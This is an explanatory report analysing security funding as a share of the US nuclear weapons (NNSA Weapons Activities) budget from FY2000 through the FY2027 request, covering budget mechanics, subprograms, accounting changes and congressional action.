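# Security as a Share of the US Nuclear Weapons Budget, 2000 to 2027

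## What the security budget pays for and how the money reaches the sites

Defense Nuclear Security (DNS) is the line in the US nuclear weapons budget that pays for guards, alarms, clearances and nuclear material accounting. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress enacted $1,245.4 million for DNS, or 6.1% of the $20,378 million Weapons Activities account.

Both amounts used to calculate security's share appear in the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the department's newest budget request to Congress. This section explains what the $1,245.4 million buys and how it relates to what the sites actually spend.

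### The agency, its sites and its contractors

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy (DOE) that designs, builds and maintains US nuclear warheads. Congress created it through an October 1999 law, partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). The Department of Defense owns the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry the warheads, and it guards the weapons it deploys. The percentages here exclude those costs, which are in a separate budget.

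NNSA has four appropriation accounts. Weapons Activities is the largest, with 80% of the agency's $25,404 million in FY2026. The other three pay for nonproliferation work, the Navy's reactors and most of the agency's federal staff, as the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows. The last account also pays the officials who oversee security from NNSA's field offices, so their salaries fall outside DNS.

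Most of the work happens at eight government-owned sites, and a private company or consortium runs each one under a management and operating contract. These contractors employ about 60,000 people, compared with roughly 2,000 federal staff. The Congressional Research Service listed the contractors below in September 2024.

| Site | Main weapons work | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Designs warheads; makes plutonium pits, the cores of their first stage | Triad National Security |
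| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Designs warheads; runs large computing and fusion experiments | Lawrence Livermore National Security |
| Sandia National Laboratories, New Mexico and California | Designs the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire a weapon | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia |
| Kansas City National Security Campus, Missouri | Makes non-nuclear parts | Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies |
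| Pantex Plant, Texas | Assembles and takes apart warheads | PanTeXas Deterrence (then taking over) |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Extracts and recycles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions |
| Y-12 National Security Complex, Tennessee | Makes uranium and lithium parts | Consolidated Nuclear Security |
| Nevada National Security Site, Nevada | Runs experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction | Mission Support and Test Services |

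The contracts generally run for five years, with options that can extend them to ten, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (February 2025), a report on the agency's reforms by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NNSA had used the last option on the Savannah River contract, which keeps the present contractor in place until 30 September 2027.

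### From request to site

Each site contractor has an approved Site Security Plan, which lists the protection the site requires and the resources needed to provide it. NNSA has to turn needs like these, such as guards' wages at Pantex, into a budget request. The Department of Energy's *Budget Planning, Formulation, Execution, and Departmental Performance Management* (2026) requires the department's chief financial officer to review the request before it goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The request then goes to Congress as part of the President's budget. It must also include estimates for the four years after the budget year.

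Congress then takes up both a defense authorization act and an Energy and Water Development appropriations act. The first approves programs and sets amounts for them, but only the second provides money, and the amounts in the two can differ widely. For FY2027, the House Armed Services Committee's bill would authorize $32.80 billion for NNSA, almost exactly the request, while the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $27.07 billion. Both figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026, updated in July). "Enacted" funding always means appropriated funding.

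The appropriations act gives Weapons Activities one sum. According to GAO's *Financial Management* (2022), the explanatory statement accompanying the act divides that sum among programs, including DNS. DOE treats the divided amounts as control levels, and its chief financial officer must handle any proposal to move money between them and notify the congressional committees where necessary. The DNS amount is therefore harder to change than an internal planning figure.

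Once the act is law, OMB apportions the money, making it available for DOE to commit during the year. The Treasury issues a warrant for it, and DOE allots it to NNSA. NNSA then obligates the money, or legally commits to pay it, to the contractor that runs Pantex. GAO found that NNSA obligated about $18 billion to its site contractors this way in FY2023. The money counts as a cost only after the work is done, which for a guard's pay means after the guard has worked the shift.

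NNSA's site contractors draw cash directly from federal accounts under a letter of credit, whereas most federal contractors send an invoice and wait for an official to approve it. The government is supposed to review each year whether the site contractors' costs were allowable. The contracts reimburse allowable costs and add a fee, so the federal government pays for guards' raises. DOE cites higher labor rates for guards and other contractor staff as one reason it wants more money for DNS in FY2027.

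The $1,245.4 million is budget authority, or permission to commit money, not the amount the sites paid out during FY2026. Nearly all of Weapons Activities is "no-year" money, which stays available until NNSA has spent it. GAO found that the account carried over $8.8 billion at the end of FY2021, up from $4.2 billion at the end of FY2017. Most carryover is money that NNSA has already committed to future work. Across Weapons Activities and the nonproliferation account, only about $1.3 billion of the $10.9 billion carried over in 2021 was uncommitted.

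Late budgets add to DOE's unspent funds. From FY2000 to FY2021, DOE operated on stopgap funding for an average of 93 days a year, without knowing its full-year budget. DOE instructs officials to spend conservatively during such periods, and the law bars them from starting new projects.

Guards are paid every two weeks, while a plutonium building can take a decade to complete, so security money is probably spent faster than the rest of the weapons budget. If so, in a year when construction budgets are growing fast, security's share of actual spending is somewhat higher than its share of appropriations. The enacted figures are still better for comparisons over many years, because Congress sets the security budget and the total weapons budget at the same time and in the same terms.

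### The six parts of the DNS line

DNS covers more than 6,000 buildings and more than 60,000 people. Its FY2026 money divides into six subprograms.

| Subprogram | FY2026 enacted ($ million) | Part of DNS |
|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 666.0 | 53.5% |
| Physical security systems | 235.4 | 18.9% |
| Security program operations and planning | 123.4 | 9.9% |
| Information security | 80.0 | 6.4% |
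| Personnel security | 76.8 | 6.2% |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 63.8 | 5.1% |
| Total | 1,245.4 | 100% |

Guards account for 53% of the security budget and 3.3% of the whole Weapons Activities budget. The money supports more than 2,200 armed, uniformed officers, including their training, firearms, ammunition, vehicles and facilities, and the exercises that test them. This comes to about $300,000 per officer, which covers these costs as well as salary.

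Physical security systems consist of barriers, sensors, cameras, access controls, explosives-detection dogs and, increasingly, defenses against drones. Much of the equipment has outlived its design life. NNSA is replacing Argus, its aging central security system, with Caerus at the sites that hold Category I quantities of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium in the amounts and forms that need the strongest protection). A separate program makes smaller repairs, starting with the equipment most likely to fail.

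Information security pays for guidance on what to classify, sweeps for listening devices and other technical surveillance, and the control of classified documents and objects. Despite its name, it does not cover network defense, which NNSA pays for from its Information Technology and Cybersecurity line, outside DNS.

Personnel security covers clearances, badges, the handling of foreign visitors, and the Human Reliability Program, which keeps checking the fitness of staff in the most sensitive jobs. Nuclear material control and accountability involves measuring plutonium and uranium, keeping records of them, and physically counting them. A fence does little to stop an employee who removes a few grams at a time, and a discrepancy in the inventory may be the first sign of the theft.

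The remaining subprogram, operations and planning, pays for site security plans, studies of how an attacker might get in, performance tests, incident reports, and checks on whether foreign owners control companies seeking classified work.

Guards, physical systems and material accounting together make up 77.5% of DNS, and information and personnel security make up 12.6%. DNS therefore pays mostly for people and hardware at the sites. The same guards and fences protect both physical assets and secrets, so these shares don't cleanly separate spending on the two.

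In some years DNS also pays for a construction project. Its FY2025 budget included $54 million for a project to shrink the protected area at Y-12, and FY2026 had nothing comparable. One such project can shift the annual share by a few tenths of a percentage point even if day-to-day security doesn't change.

### Narrow, middle and broad shares

NNSA keeps some of its protective spending outside DNS, so no single percentage serves every purpose. Three percentages are useful, each calculated as a share of total Weapons Activities.

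The **narrow share** is DNS divided by Weapons Activities, the 6.1% given at the start. It measures how much of the weapons budget goes to conventional site security (guards, barriers, clearances, and material accounting). It is also the best share to track over time, because DNS had a direct predecessor in the older "safeguards and security" line.

The **middle share** adds NNSA's cybersecurity subtotal to DNS and was 7.9% in FY2026. It covers protection of both the sites and their computer networks, which is closer to what a company would call its security budget. It excludes the ordinary information technology in the same budget line as cybersecurity.

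The **broad share**, which reached 10.1%, adds secure transport (the federal agents, armored vehicles and aircraft that move weapons and nuclear material between sites). It measures how much of the budget goes to protecting weapons, materials and information, both in place and in transit, but it also counts some ordinary transport as security.

The shares here exclude an additional $3,885 million that a separate law, P.L. 119-21, gave Weapons Activities. This follows DOE and the Congressional Research Service, which both list the money separately from the regular FY2026 appropriation. NNSA can use it through FY2029 and planned to commit most of it in FY2026. None of it went to DNS, cybersecurity or transport, so adding all of it to the FY2026 total would lower the narrow share from 6.1% to 5.1%.

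Security's share of the budget can fall even when security funding rises. The FY2027 request would raise DNS by 5% and the whole account by 35%, which would lower the narrow share to 4.8%.

### Direct and indirect cost

All three shares count only protection that has its own budget line, and whether a cost has one depends on how the contractor accounts for it. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2025), a report on financial reporting, distinguishes direct costs, which are charged to the program or programs that benefit from them, from indirect costs, which the contractor cannot assign to a single program and so puts into a pool.

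Suppose a laboratory does $80 million of weapons research and $20 million of work for outside customers. It charges a gate officer's pay straight to the DNS line, a direct cost that appears in the federal budget as security. It also spends $1 million on escorts for repair crews in classified buildings. This is an indirect cost, which the laboratory pools and spreads over all its work in proportion to size. The weapons research program pays $800,000 and the outside customers pay $200,000, and the $800,000 appears in the federal budget as research.

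GAO found that NNSA and Congress have had trouble comparing costs between sites because contractors have some freedom in how they sort and track them. The amounts affected could be large, since mission support made up about 25 to 50 percent of total costs at DOE's site contractors in FY2015, according to GAO. That category includes infrastructure, facilities and grounds as well as security.

Some security money comes from outside customers rather than the appropriation. A customer that commissions work from one of the laboratories pays part of the site's base security cost, an arrangement NNSA calls full cost recovery. A customer whose project needs extra guards for a long period pays for them directly.

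## Enacted security funding from 2000 to 2012

Security made up 10.0% of Weapons Activities in FY2002, its highest enacted share from FY2000 to FY2004. That budget year began about three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The budget line, then called "safeguards and security", included cybersecurity, so its closest present-day counterpart is the middle share.

The amounts below are what DOE calls comparable appropriations. They are the amounts Congress enacted, adjusted for money that DOE moved between budget lines, so that a past year matches the layout of a later budget request. DOE normally publishes the settled figure in the request for two years later, so the FY2002 figure is in the FY2004 request. The FY2004 figure is an exception and comes from the FY2005 request. The enacted series ends with FY2004, and the rows for FY2005 to FY2012 are blank.

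| Fiscal year | Safeguards and security ($ million) | Weapons Activities ($ million) | Share | Supplemental money and rescissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 393.8 | 4,563.5 | 8.6% | Security includes a $20.0 million supplemental for cybersecurity |
| 2001 | 411.4 | 4,951.7 | 8.3% | Security lost $0.8 million to a rescission |
| 2002 | 554.4 | 5,542.2 | 10.0% | Security includes emergency supplemental money and lost $0.4 million to a rescission |
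| 2003 | 529 | 5,961 | 8.9% | Account includes a $67 million supplemental and lost $39 million to a rescission |
| 2004 | 553 | 6,234 | 8.9% | Account lost $37 million to a rescission |
| 2005–2012 | | | | |

A supplemental is extra money that Congress appropriates during the year, and a rescission cancels money it has already provided. DOE changed what it counted three times in these five years, so the percentages are not one continuous series. The largest change came in FY2001.

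### From site overhead to a direct line

Until FY2001 the weapons sites paid for security, such as guards and alarms, out of overhead, according to *Secure Transportation Asset*, a part of the Department of Energy's FY2002 budget request that includes the security chapter. The FY2000 budget therefore had no line for the running cost of security. The $393.8 million in the table is DOE's later reconstruction of what the sites had spent, plus two construction projects, at Los Alamos and Pantex.

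The change followed heavy criticism. GAO recounted that in June 1999 a presidential advisory board described the weapons laboratories as "science at its best" and "security at its worst". DOE then amended its FY2001 request to give security a separate budget, offset by cuts to other programs, and Congress agreed. The conference statement in the Congressional Record shows the same transfer outside the weapons account, where one program lost $14.1 million because its security costs had moved elsewhere.

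Inside Weapons Activities the new line received $377.6 million, and Congress took $310.8 million of security costs out of the other lines. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, from the FY2002 request, gives the split:

- $210.0 million from the line that ran the sites' buildings and facilities
- $60.9 million from the research campaigns
- $20.9 million from the budget for federal staff
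- $19.0 million from work on the warheads themselves.

So about 82% of the new line was money already in the weapons account under other names. The two construction projects, which had their own lines and did not depend on overhead, made up another $20.8 million. The remaining amount, about $46 million, did not come from other weapons lines.

Suppose a plant receives $100 million a year for weapons work and spends $8 million of it on 80 guards. It charges their pay to overhead, which is spread across its weapons programs, so the budget lists $100 million for those programs and security's recorded share is zero. The next year, Congress cuts the programs to $92 million and creates an $8 million security line. The recorded share rises to 8%, although the plant's total funding and number of guards have not changed.

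The table uses DOE's reconstruction of FY2000, which removes this illusion. Measured the same way in both years, security cost $393.8 million in FY2000 and $394.7 million in FY2001, and spending on guards rose by less than 4%. Any comparison with a year before FY2000 would need a similar reconstruction, because a search for "security" in those budgets would miss most of the cost.

The Department of Energy (DOE) reported that the move also gave NNSA a better view of what each site was doing and more control over it. But sites lost some flexibility. A site that pays its guards from overhead can shift money during the year as its work changes, while a direct line fixes the amount in advance. DOE asked for more program management money in FY2002 to improve its planning.

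Outside customers' overhead payments had covered part of the sites' security costs, all of which the new line now covered. DOE recovered the customers' share separately and subtracted it from the account total, as the FY2004 edition of the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities* explains. The deduction was $28.9 million in FY2001 and $29.0 million in FY2002. It reduced the Weapons Activities total but not the security line, so a share calculated from the published figures for those years compares gross security funding with a net total. Subtracting the deduction from security as well lowers the FY2002 share from 10.0% to 9.5%.

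FY2001 shows how much these choices matter, because DOE has given three figures for the same security work that year. Congress originally appropriated $377.6 million. A few months later DOE restated this as $394.7 million, mainly by adding the $28.9 million for outside customers and moving $11.6 million for federal security staff at Y-12 to another line. The next year's request, in DOE's *Corporate Context for NNSA (NS) Programs*, raised the figure again to $411.4 million. These amounts are 7.5%, 7.8% and 8.3% of the respective account totals that DOE published with them.

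### What the money after September 2001 bought

Immediately after the attacks, NNSA put more guards on duty at every site, and its Administrator inspected six critical facilities. On 19 September it set up a task force to review twelve areas of security and operations. It also began technical studies of how a high-speed, high-energy attack would affect buildings that held weapons or nuclear material.

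Security funding rose within the year. Before the attacks, the administration had requested $448.9 million for FY2002, $37.5 million more than the FY2001 level. The final amount was $106.0 million above that request. Comparing the original request with the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Summary*, from the FY2003 request, shows that $56.0 million of the addition went to guards, $30.0 million to cybersecurity and $20.0 million to program management. Alarms, clearances and material accounting received nothing beyond the original request.

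About a quarter of the rise from FY2001 to FY2002 was therefore in the President's budget before September 2001 and cannot be attributed to the attacks.

The final figures for FY2002 are in the Department of Energy's *Facilities and Infrastructure Recapitalization Program*, a part of the FY2004 request that also includes the security chapter. Guards account for even more of the money in these figures.

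| Element | FY2001 ($ million) | FY2002 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective forces | 219.4 | 297.5 | +78.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 31.0 | 88.0 | +57.0 |
| Program management | 27.9 | 43.3 | +15.4 |
| Personnel security | 15.0 | 19.7 | +4.7 |
| Material control and accountability | 22.6 | 25.3 | +2.7 |
| Information security | 18.5 | 20.1 | +1.5 |
| Physical security systems | 56.2 | 51.0 | −5.2 |
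| Construction | 20.7 | 9.6 | −11.1 |
| Total | 411.4 | 554.4 | +143.0 |

Guards account for 55% of the rise and cybersecurity for 40%. Between the first and final accounts of FY2002, funding for guards grew by $18.7 million, while funding for physical security systems fell by $12.9 million. Sites may have needed guards immediately but been able to wait for new sensors, although a change in how NNSA classified its costs could have the same effect.

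Not all of the money for guards paid for additional officers. Overtime already averaged 27% across the weapons sites before the attacks, and contract costs were rising at Y-12 and Pantex. NNSA's goal for FY2004 was to reduce unscheduled overtime to 25% or less, so long shifts evidently remained a normal way to staff posts.

Spending on security systems and construction together fell by $16.3 million, so upgrades account for none of the net increase, even though DOE listed physical improvements among its responses to the attacks. Most of the drop was in construction, where the Pantex project had received its last funding in FY2001 and the Los Alamos project was past its most expensive year.

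The FY2002 increase paid for a higher state of alert under the existing threat requirements. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets these requirements in a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The version revised after the September 11 attacks was still a draft when DOE sent Congress its FY2004 request, and DOE planned to include its cost in later budgets.

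Security spending at all DOE sites rose by $154.3 million from FY2001 to FY2002, and the Weapons Activities account supplied $143.5 million of the increase, before the small rescission. Outside that account, DOE spent another $275.4 million on security at its cleanup and closure sites in FY2002. The account also excluded background investigations for clearances, for which DOE's central security office paid the FBI and the federal personnel agency.

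### Taking cybersecurity out

DOE listed cybersecurity separately within safeguards and security from the start of the series, so the share can be calculated with or without it through FY2002.

| Fiscal year | Cybersecurity ($ million) | Share with cybersecurity | Share without cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 36.5 | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| 2001 | 31.0 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 2002 | 88.0 | 10.0% | 8.4% |

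In FY2002 the share rose by 1.7 percentage points for the whole line and by 0.7 points without cybersecurity. Guards and cybersecurity each added a little under one point, and the other elements together subtracted 0.2 points. Cybersecurity had such a large effect because its funding nearly tripled from a low base.

Much of that growth had little to do with terrorism. Late in FY2000, NNSA used supplemental money to start a five-year program to improve its computer security. It received nothing for the program in FY2001 and requested $30.0 million for FY2002. The plans included intrusion detection, tighter control over file access, and workstations without disks, which would make it harder for employees to carry data away. The $30.0 million added after the attacks was in addition to the $30.0 million already requested.

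Cybersecurity got its own budget line later. The Department of Energy's *FY 2006 Congressional Budget Request*, published in early 2005, still treated it as part of safeguards and security. The FY2002 figure to compare with today's DNS line is therefore 8.4%, against 6.1% in FY2026. The figure to compare with the middle share is 10.0%, against 7.9%. By either measure, security's share of the weapons budget was about two percentage points higher in FY2002 than in FY2026.

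### Putting the years on the same footing

The account total changed as well. In FY2000, Weapons Activities included $238.0 million for "program direction", the salaries and expenses of federal staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Office of the Administrator* describes how the FY2002 appropriations act combined this money with similar funds from elsewhere in the agency. DOE's restated total for FY2001 also excludes program direction. Removing it from the FY2000 total raises that year's security share from 8.6% to 9.1%.

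The security figures for FY2003 and FY2004 come from the overview in the Department of Energy's *FY 2005 Congressional Budget Request* and are probably already net of the charge for outside customers. The overview has no separate deduction for that charge, and its program lines add up to the account total without one. Its FY2004 figure of $553 million is also closer to the administration's request after the charge ($556.8 million) than before it ($585.8 million).

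The next table excludes program direction from every year. Shares in the same column are on the same basis, so they can be compared with each other.

| Fiscal year | Whole security line | Without cybersecurity | Whole line after deducting the customer charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 9.1% | 8.3% | |
| 2001 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2002 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| 2003 | | | 8.9% |
| 2004 | | | 8.9% |

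The FY2000 row is slightly less certain than the others because DOE did not restate that year in the same detail. The subtraction used for FY2000 gives 8.2% when applied to FY2001, compared with 8.3% from DOE's restated figures, so the FY2000 error is probably about a tenth of a percentage point.

The response to the attacks looks smaller when cybersecurity is left out, because the share was 8.3% in FY2000 and 8.4% in FY2002. Spending on guards, barriers, clearances and material accounting rose by 31% over those two years, but the rest of the weapons budget grew almost as fast. Security's share fell in FY2001, when its funding stayed flat while the account grew by 11%, and the emergency money roughly restored it.

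Security funding rose slightly in FY2003, from $525.5 million to $529 million, when the customer charge is deducted from the FY2002 figure, as in the last column. The published figures show a fall from $554.4 million because they don't deduct the charge. Security's share fell because the account grew by nearly 8%.

Inflation was modest in these years, but it accounts for some of the growth. The Consumer Price Index for all urban consumers averaged 172.2 in 2000, 179.9 in 2002 and 188.9 in 2004. In 2004 dollars, the security line rose from $432 million in FY2000 to $582 million in FY2002, a real increase of 35%. On the net basis, it was $552 million in FY2002 and $553 million in FY2004, so real funding stayed roughly at the level it had reached after the attacks.

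### Signs of a later peak

The administration's FY2003 request, sent to Congress in early 2002, would have cut security funding by 8%, to $510.0 million. Congress had not passed a full budget when the fiscal year began, and NNSA kept security spending at the FY2002 level, including the emergency money. The final appropriation did not include the proposed cut.

Two years later, the administration requested $677 million for FY2005, an increase of 22% that would have brought security to 10.3% of the account. This time the new threat standard was ready, and the Department of Energy (2004) presented it in testimony to Congress in March, together with its request for $1.38 billion for security across the whole department. The administration again planned the increase as temporary, with security in the weapons budget falling back to between $575 million and $591 million a year from FY2006 to FY2009.

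One year later NNSA abandoned that projection. The Department of Energy's FY2006 request added $979 million for safeguards and security over five years, while cutting $3.0 billion from the programs that maintain and study the warheads. The increase brought projected security funding to roughly $780 million a year, or about 11% of the planned weapons account. These figures are plans, not appropriations, and the same request enlarged the account by moving environmental cleanup at NNSA sites into it. Even so, security's share probably peaked after FY2004, above its FY2002 level of 10.0%.

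## Enacted security funding from 2013 to 2027

In FY2024 DNS received $1,038.4 million, or 5.4% of Weapons Activities, far below the 10% share that Congress enacted for security for FY2002. The share rose to 6.1% in FY2026. The administration's FY2027 request would increase security funding but lower its share to 4.8%, the lowest of any year shown here.

The rows for FY2013 to FY2023 are blank, and the enacted series resumes with FY2024. The amounts from FY2025 onward come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

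| Fiscal year | Status | DNS ($ million) | Weapons Activities ($ million) | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | | | | |
| 2024 | Enacted | 1,038.4 | 19,108 | 5.4% |
| 2025 | Enacted | 1,084.1 | 19,293 | 5.6% |
| 2026 | Enacted | 1,245.4 | 20,378 | 6.1% |
| 2027 | Requested | 1,305.8 | 27,441 | 4.8% |

Funding rose in FY2026 partly because DOE moved the cost of guarding one site into DNS. The table leaves out the $3,885 million from Public Law 119-21.

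### The fall since 2002

The FY2002 amount comparable with today's DNS line, which excludes cybersecurity, is $466.4 million, or 8.4% of the account.

The Consumer Price Index averaged 313.7 in 2024, 74% more than in 2002. The next table puts both years in 2024 dollars.

| | FY2002 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, current dollars ($ million) | 466.4 | 1,038.4 | +123% |
| Weapons Activities, current dollars ($ million) | 5,542 | 19,108 | +245% |
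| Security, 2024 dollars ($ million) | 813 | 1,038 | +28% |
| Weapons Activities, 2024 dollars ($ million) | 9,664 | 19,108 | +98% |
| Share | 8.4% | 5.4% | −3.0 points |

Security's share fell only because the rest of the account grew faster. Security funding rose by more than a quarter after inflation, while the account nearly doubled. If the account had only kept up with inflation, the FY2024 security budget would have been 10.7% of it.

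The 28% real increase is probably an underestimate. Deducting the charge for outside customers from the FY2002 security line raises it to 36%. Changes in what Weapons Activities covers also affect the comparison, but they could hardly explain a near doubling of the budget.

These two years don't show when the decline happened. In early 2005, DOE planned to spend about 11% of the account on security for the rest of that decade, so most of the decline probably came later.

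### Savannah River and the rise in FY2026

DNS funding grew by $161.3 million, or 15%, in FY2026, while Weapons Activities funding grew by 6%. Most of the DNS increase went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where DNS funding rose from $9.9 million to $131.1 million.

Savannah River houses both NNSA's tritium work and a program to clean up waste and contamination from Cold War production. The DOE office that runs the cleanup used to pay for most of the site's security from its own appropriation, outside Weapons Activities. DOE then transferred that responsibility to NNSA, which could increase security spending in the weapons budget even if security at the site stayed the same.

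The loss of the $54.0 million that DNS had for construction at Y-12 in FY2025 partly hides the transfer.

| Source of the change in DNS, FY2025 to FY2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Savannah River Site | +121.2 |
| Y-12 construction project | −54.0 |
| Everything else | +94.1 |
| Total | +161.3 |

Removing these items one at a time gives three accounts of the same year.

| Basis | FY2025 share | FY2026 share |
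|---|---|---|
| All of DNS | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| Without Savannah River | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Without Savannah River or the Y-12 project | 5.3% | 5.5% |

The last row is the best guide to day-to-day security at the other sites. Security funding there grew by 9% in FY2026, somewhat faster than the account. Security's share therefore rose by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the published figures.

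It is less clear how much security spending changed at Savannah River itself, because NNSA's budget doesn't include what the cleanup account paid there in FY2025. If that account paid $121.2 million for the work NNSA took over, the transfer explains the whole increase and DOE spent no more on security at the site than before. If it paid less, some of the increase was new money.

The transfer also affects comparisons with the early 2000s. The FY2002 figures for Weapons Activities left out security at DOE's cleanup and closure sites. If that category covered most of Savannah River's guards, as seems likely, FY2002's 8.4% should be compared with about 5.5%, not 6.1%, so the gap is almost three percentage points.

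### The $3,885 million outside the regular appropriation

Public Law 119-21, a 2025 budget law, set out what its extra money for Weapons Activities was for:

- $1,000 million to speed up construction of NNSA facilities
- $1,500 million to modernize production of the two main stages of a warhead, split equally between them
- $540 million for overdue maintenance and repairs
- $400 million for the warhead of a new sea-launched cruise missile
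- $200 million for early studies of warheads
- $245 million for uranium centrifuges, artificial intelligence and an evaluation of spent fuel reprocessing.

The list includes nothing for DNS, so the money can only lower security's share. The size and timing of the drop depend on when one counts the money, because Congress passed the law during FY2025 but the money remains available through FY2029.

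| Treatment of the $3,885 million | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| All counted in FY2025 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| All counted in FY2026 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over FY2026 to FY2029 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Counting all of it in FY2026 is closest to NNSA's plan for committing the money. On that basis, the FY2026 peak disappears and the share declines steadily from 5.6% to 4.8%. The FY2027 request is 35% above the regular FY2026 appropriation but only 13% above everything Weapons Activities received for that year.

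Regular appropriations and Public Law 119-21 can fund the same program. The W80-5 cruise missile warhead received $186.0 million from the regular FY2026 appropriation. NNSA assigned another $272.3 million from Public Law 119-21 to the warhead's FY2026 needs and planned to commit the remaining $127.7 million by FY2027. The FY2027 request therefore contains no new money for the W80-5, although work on it continues. Leaving out the Public Law 119-21 money understates the weapons budget in both years.

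The regular appropriation is still the better basis for a long series, because the 2025 law was a one-time addition for selected projects. For the share of NNSA's available money that went to security in FY2026, the right figure is 5.1%.

### Why the FY2027 request lowers the share

From FY2025 to the FY2027 request, DNS grows by 20% and Weapons Activities by 42%. DNS's share of Weapons Activities therefore falls from 5.6% to 4.8%, a relative decline of about 15%.

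The next table separates the two causes by changing one amount at a time.

| | Weapons Activities at FY2025 level | Weapons Activities at FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| DNS at FY2025 level | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| DNS at FY2027 request | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The planned security increase would raise the share by 1.1 percentage points if the account stayed at its FY2025 size. Growth in the account would lower the share by 1.7 points if DNS funding stayed at its FY2025 level. These effects don't add up to the total change of −0.9 points because a given increase in security funding moves the share less when the account is larger. Averaged over the two possible orders of applying the changes, security contributes about +1.0 point and the account −1.8 points.

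The change at Savannah River accounts for more than half of the $221.7 million increase in DNS funding. The site's FY2027 amount is probably close to its FY2026 level. If so, DNS funding for the other sites grows by only about 9% over the two years, or about 3% in real terms assuming 3% annual inflation, and falls from 5.6% to 4.3% of the account.

Inflation affects security funding and the weapons budget equally, so it doesn't change security's share. After adjusting for inflation, funding for security at most sites would be slightly higher than in FY2025, but its share would fall because the weapons budget would be about a third higher.

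The FY2027 request shows where the rest of the money would go.

| Part of Weapons Activities | Increase over FY2026 ($ million) | Part of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Production Modernization | 3,458.8 | 49.0% |
| Infrastructure and Operations | 1,413.3 | 20.0% |
| Research, technology and engineering | 1,257.4 | 17.8% |
| Stockpile Management | 551.2 | 7.8% |
| Information technology and cybersecurity | 247.0 | 3.5% |
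| Secure transport | 138.3 | 2.0% |
| Defense Nuclear Security | 60.4 | 0.9% |
| Other changes, net | −63.2 | −0.9% |
| Total | 7,063.2 | 100% |

Plutonium accounts for much of the first row. NNSA wants to be able to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Its plutonium programs at Los Alamos, Savannah River and elsewhere would receive $2,279.8 million more than in FY2026, which is 38 times the increase for DNS.

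To keep security at its FY2026 share, DOE would have had to request $1,677 million for DNS, $371 million more than it did. It had no obvious reason to do so, because guards protect a site's perimeter, buildings and material, and a plant that doubles its spending on new machinery inside the same fence may need no more guards. Most of the security cost that construction creates also comes later, because a plutonium building holds no plutonium until it is finished. A low share in a year of heavy construction is therefore weak evidence that NNSA is neglecting security, and it may understate the cost of guarding the finished buildings.

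### What Congress has done with the request

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not enacted a full-year budget for FY2027. The 4.8% share is therefore based on a proposed budget, and the committees' totals differ by more than $5 billion. The Congressional Research Service compared the Weapons Activities totals in four of the proposals. The last column uses the requested $1,305.8 million for DNS in every row, to show how much the total alone affects the share.

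| Proposal | Weapons Activities ($ million) | Share with DNS as requested |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | 27,441 | 4.8% |
| House Armed Services Committee, authorization | 27,586 | 4.7% |
| Senate Armed Services Committee, authorization | 27,016 | 4.8% |
| House Appropriations Committee, appropriation | 22,069 | 5.9% |

The Senate Armed Services Committee's report also gives a total of $27,515 million in one place, which would make the share 4.7%. The difference hardly matters here because authorization bills don't provide money.

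The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give Weapons Activities 8% more than in FY2026, instead of the 35% requested. The committee cited limited resources and $2.61 billion that NNSA had not yet committed. Its bill would fund many weapons programs below the request while sparing Stockpile Management, so DNS may not receive the full $1,305.8 million. If DNS stayed at its FY2026 level, its share of the House total would be 5.6%. The share would fall to 4.8% only if the committee cut DNS to about $1,050 million, 16% below FY2026. The large drop in DNS's share under the request therefore depends mainly on whether Congress accepts the requested total for Weapons Activities.

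The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own Energy and Water bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

Some of the committees' security instructions do not specify a funding amount. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would require quarterly briefings on drone flights near nuclear weapons facilities. The House Appropriations Committee asked for a briefing on defenses against drones and encouraged NNSA to evaluate and deploy systems that detect wireless intrusions. Such work could add to the sites' security costs in later years.

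NNSA is operating under a stopgap law that the President signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law continues funding at the FY2026 rate until 11 December and generally bars new projects (Congressional Record, 2026). It makes exceptions for a few parts of Weapons Activities, including two construction projects at the Nevada site and a power upgrade at Los Alamos, but none for DNS.

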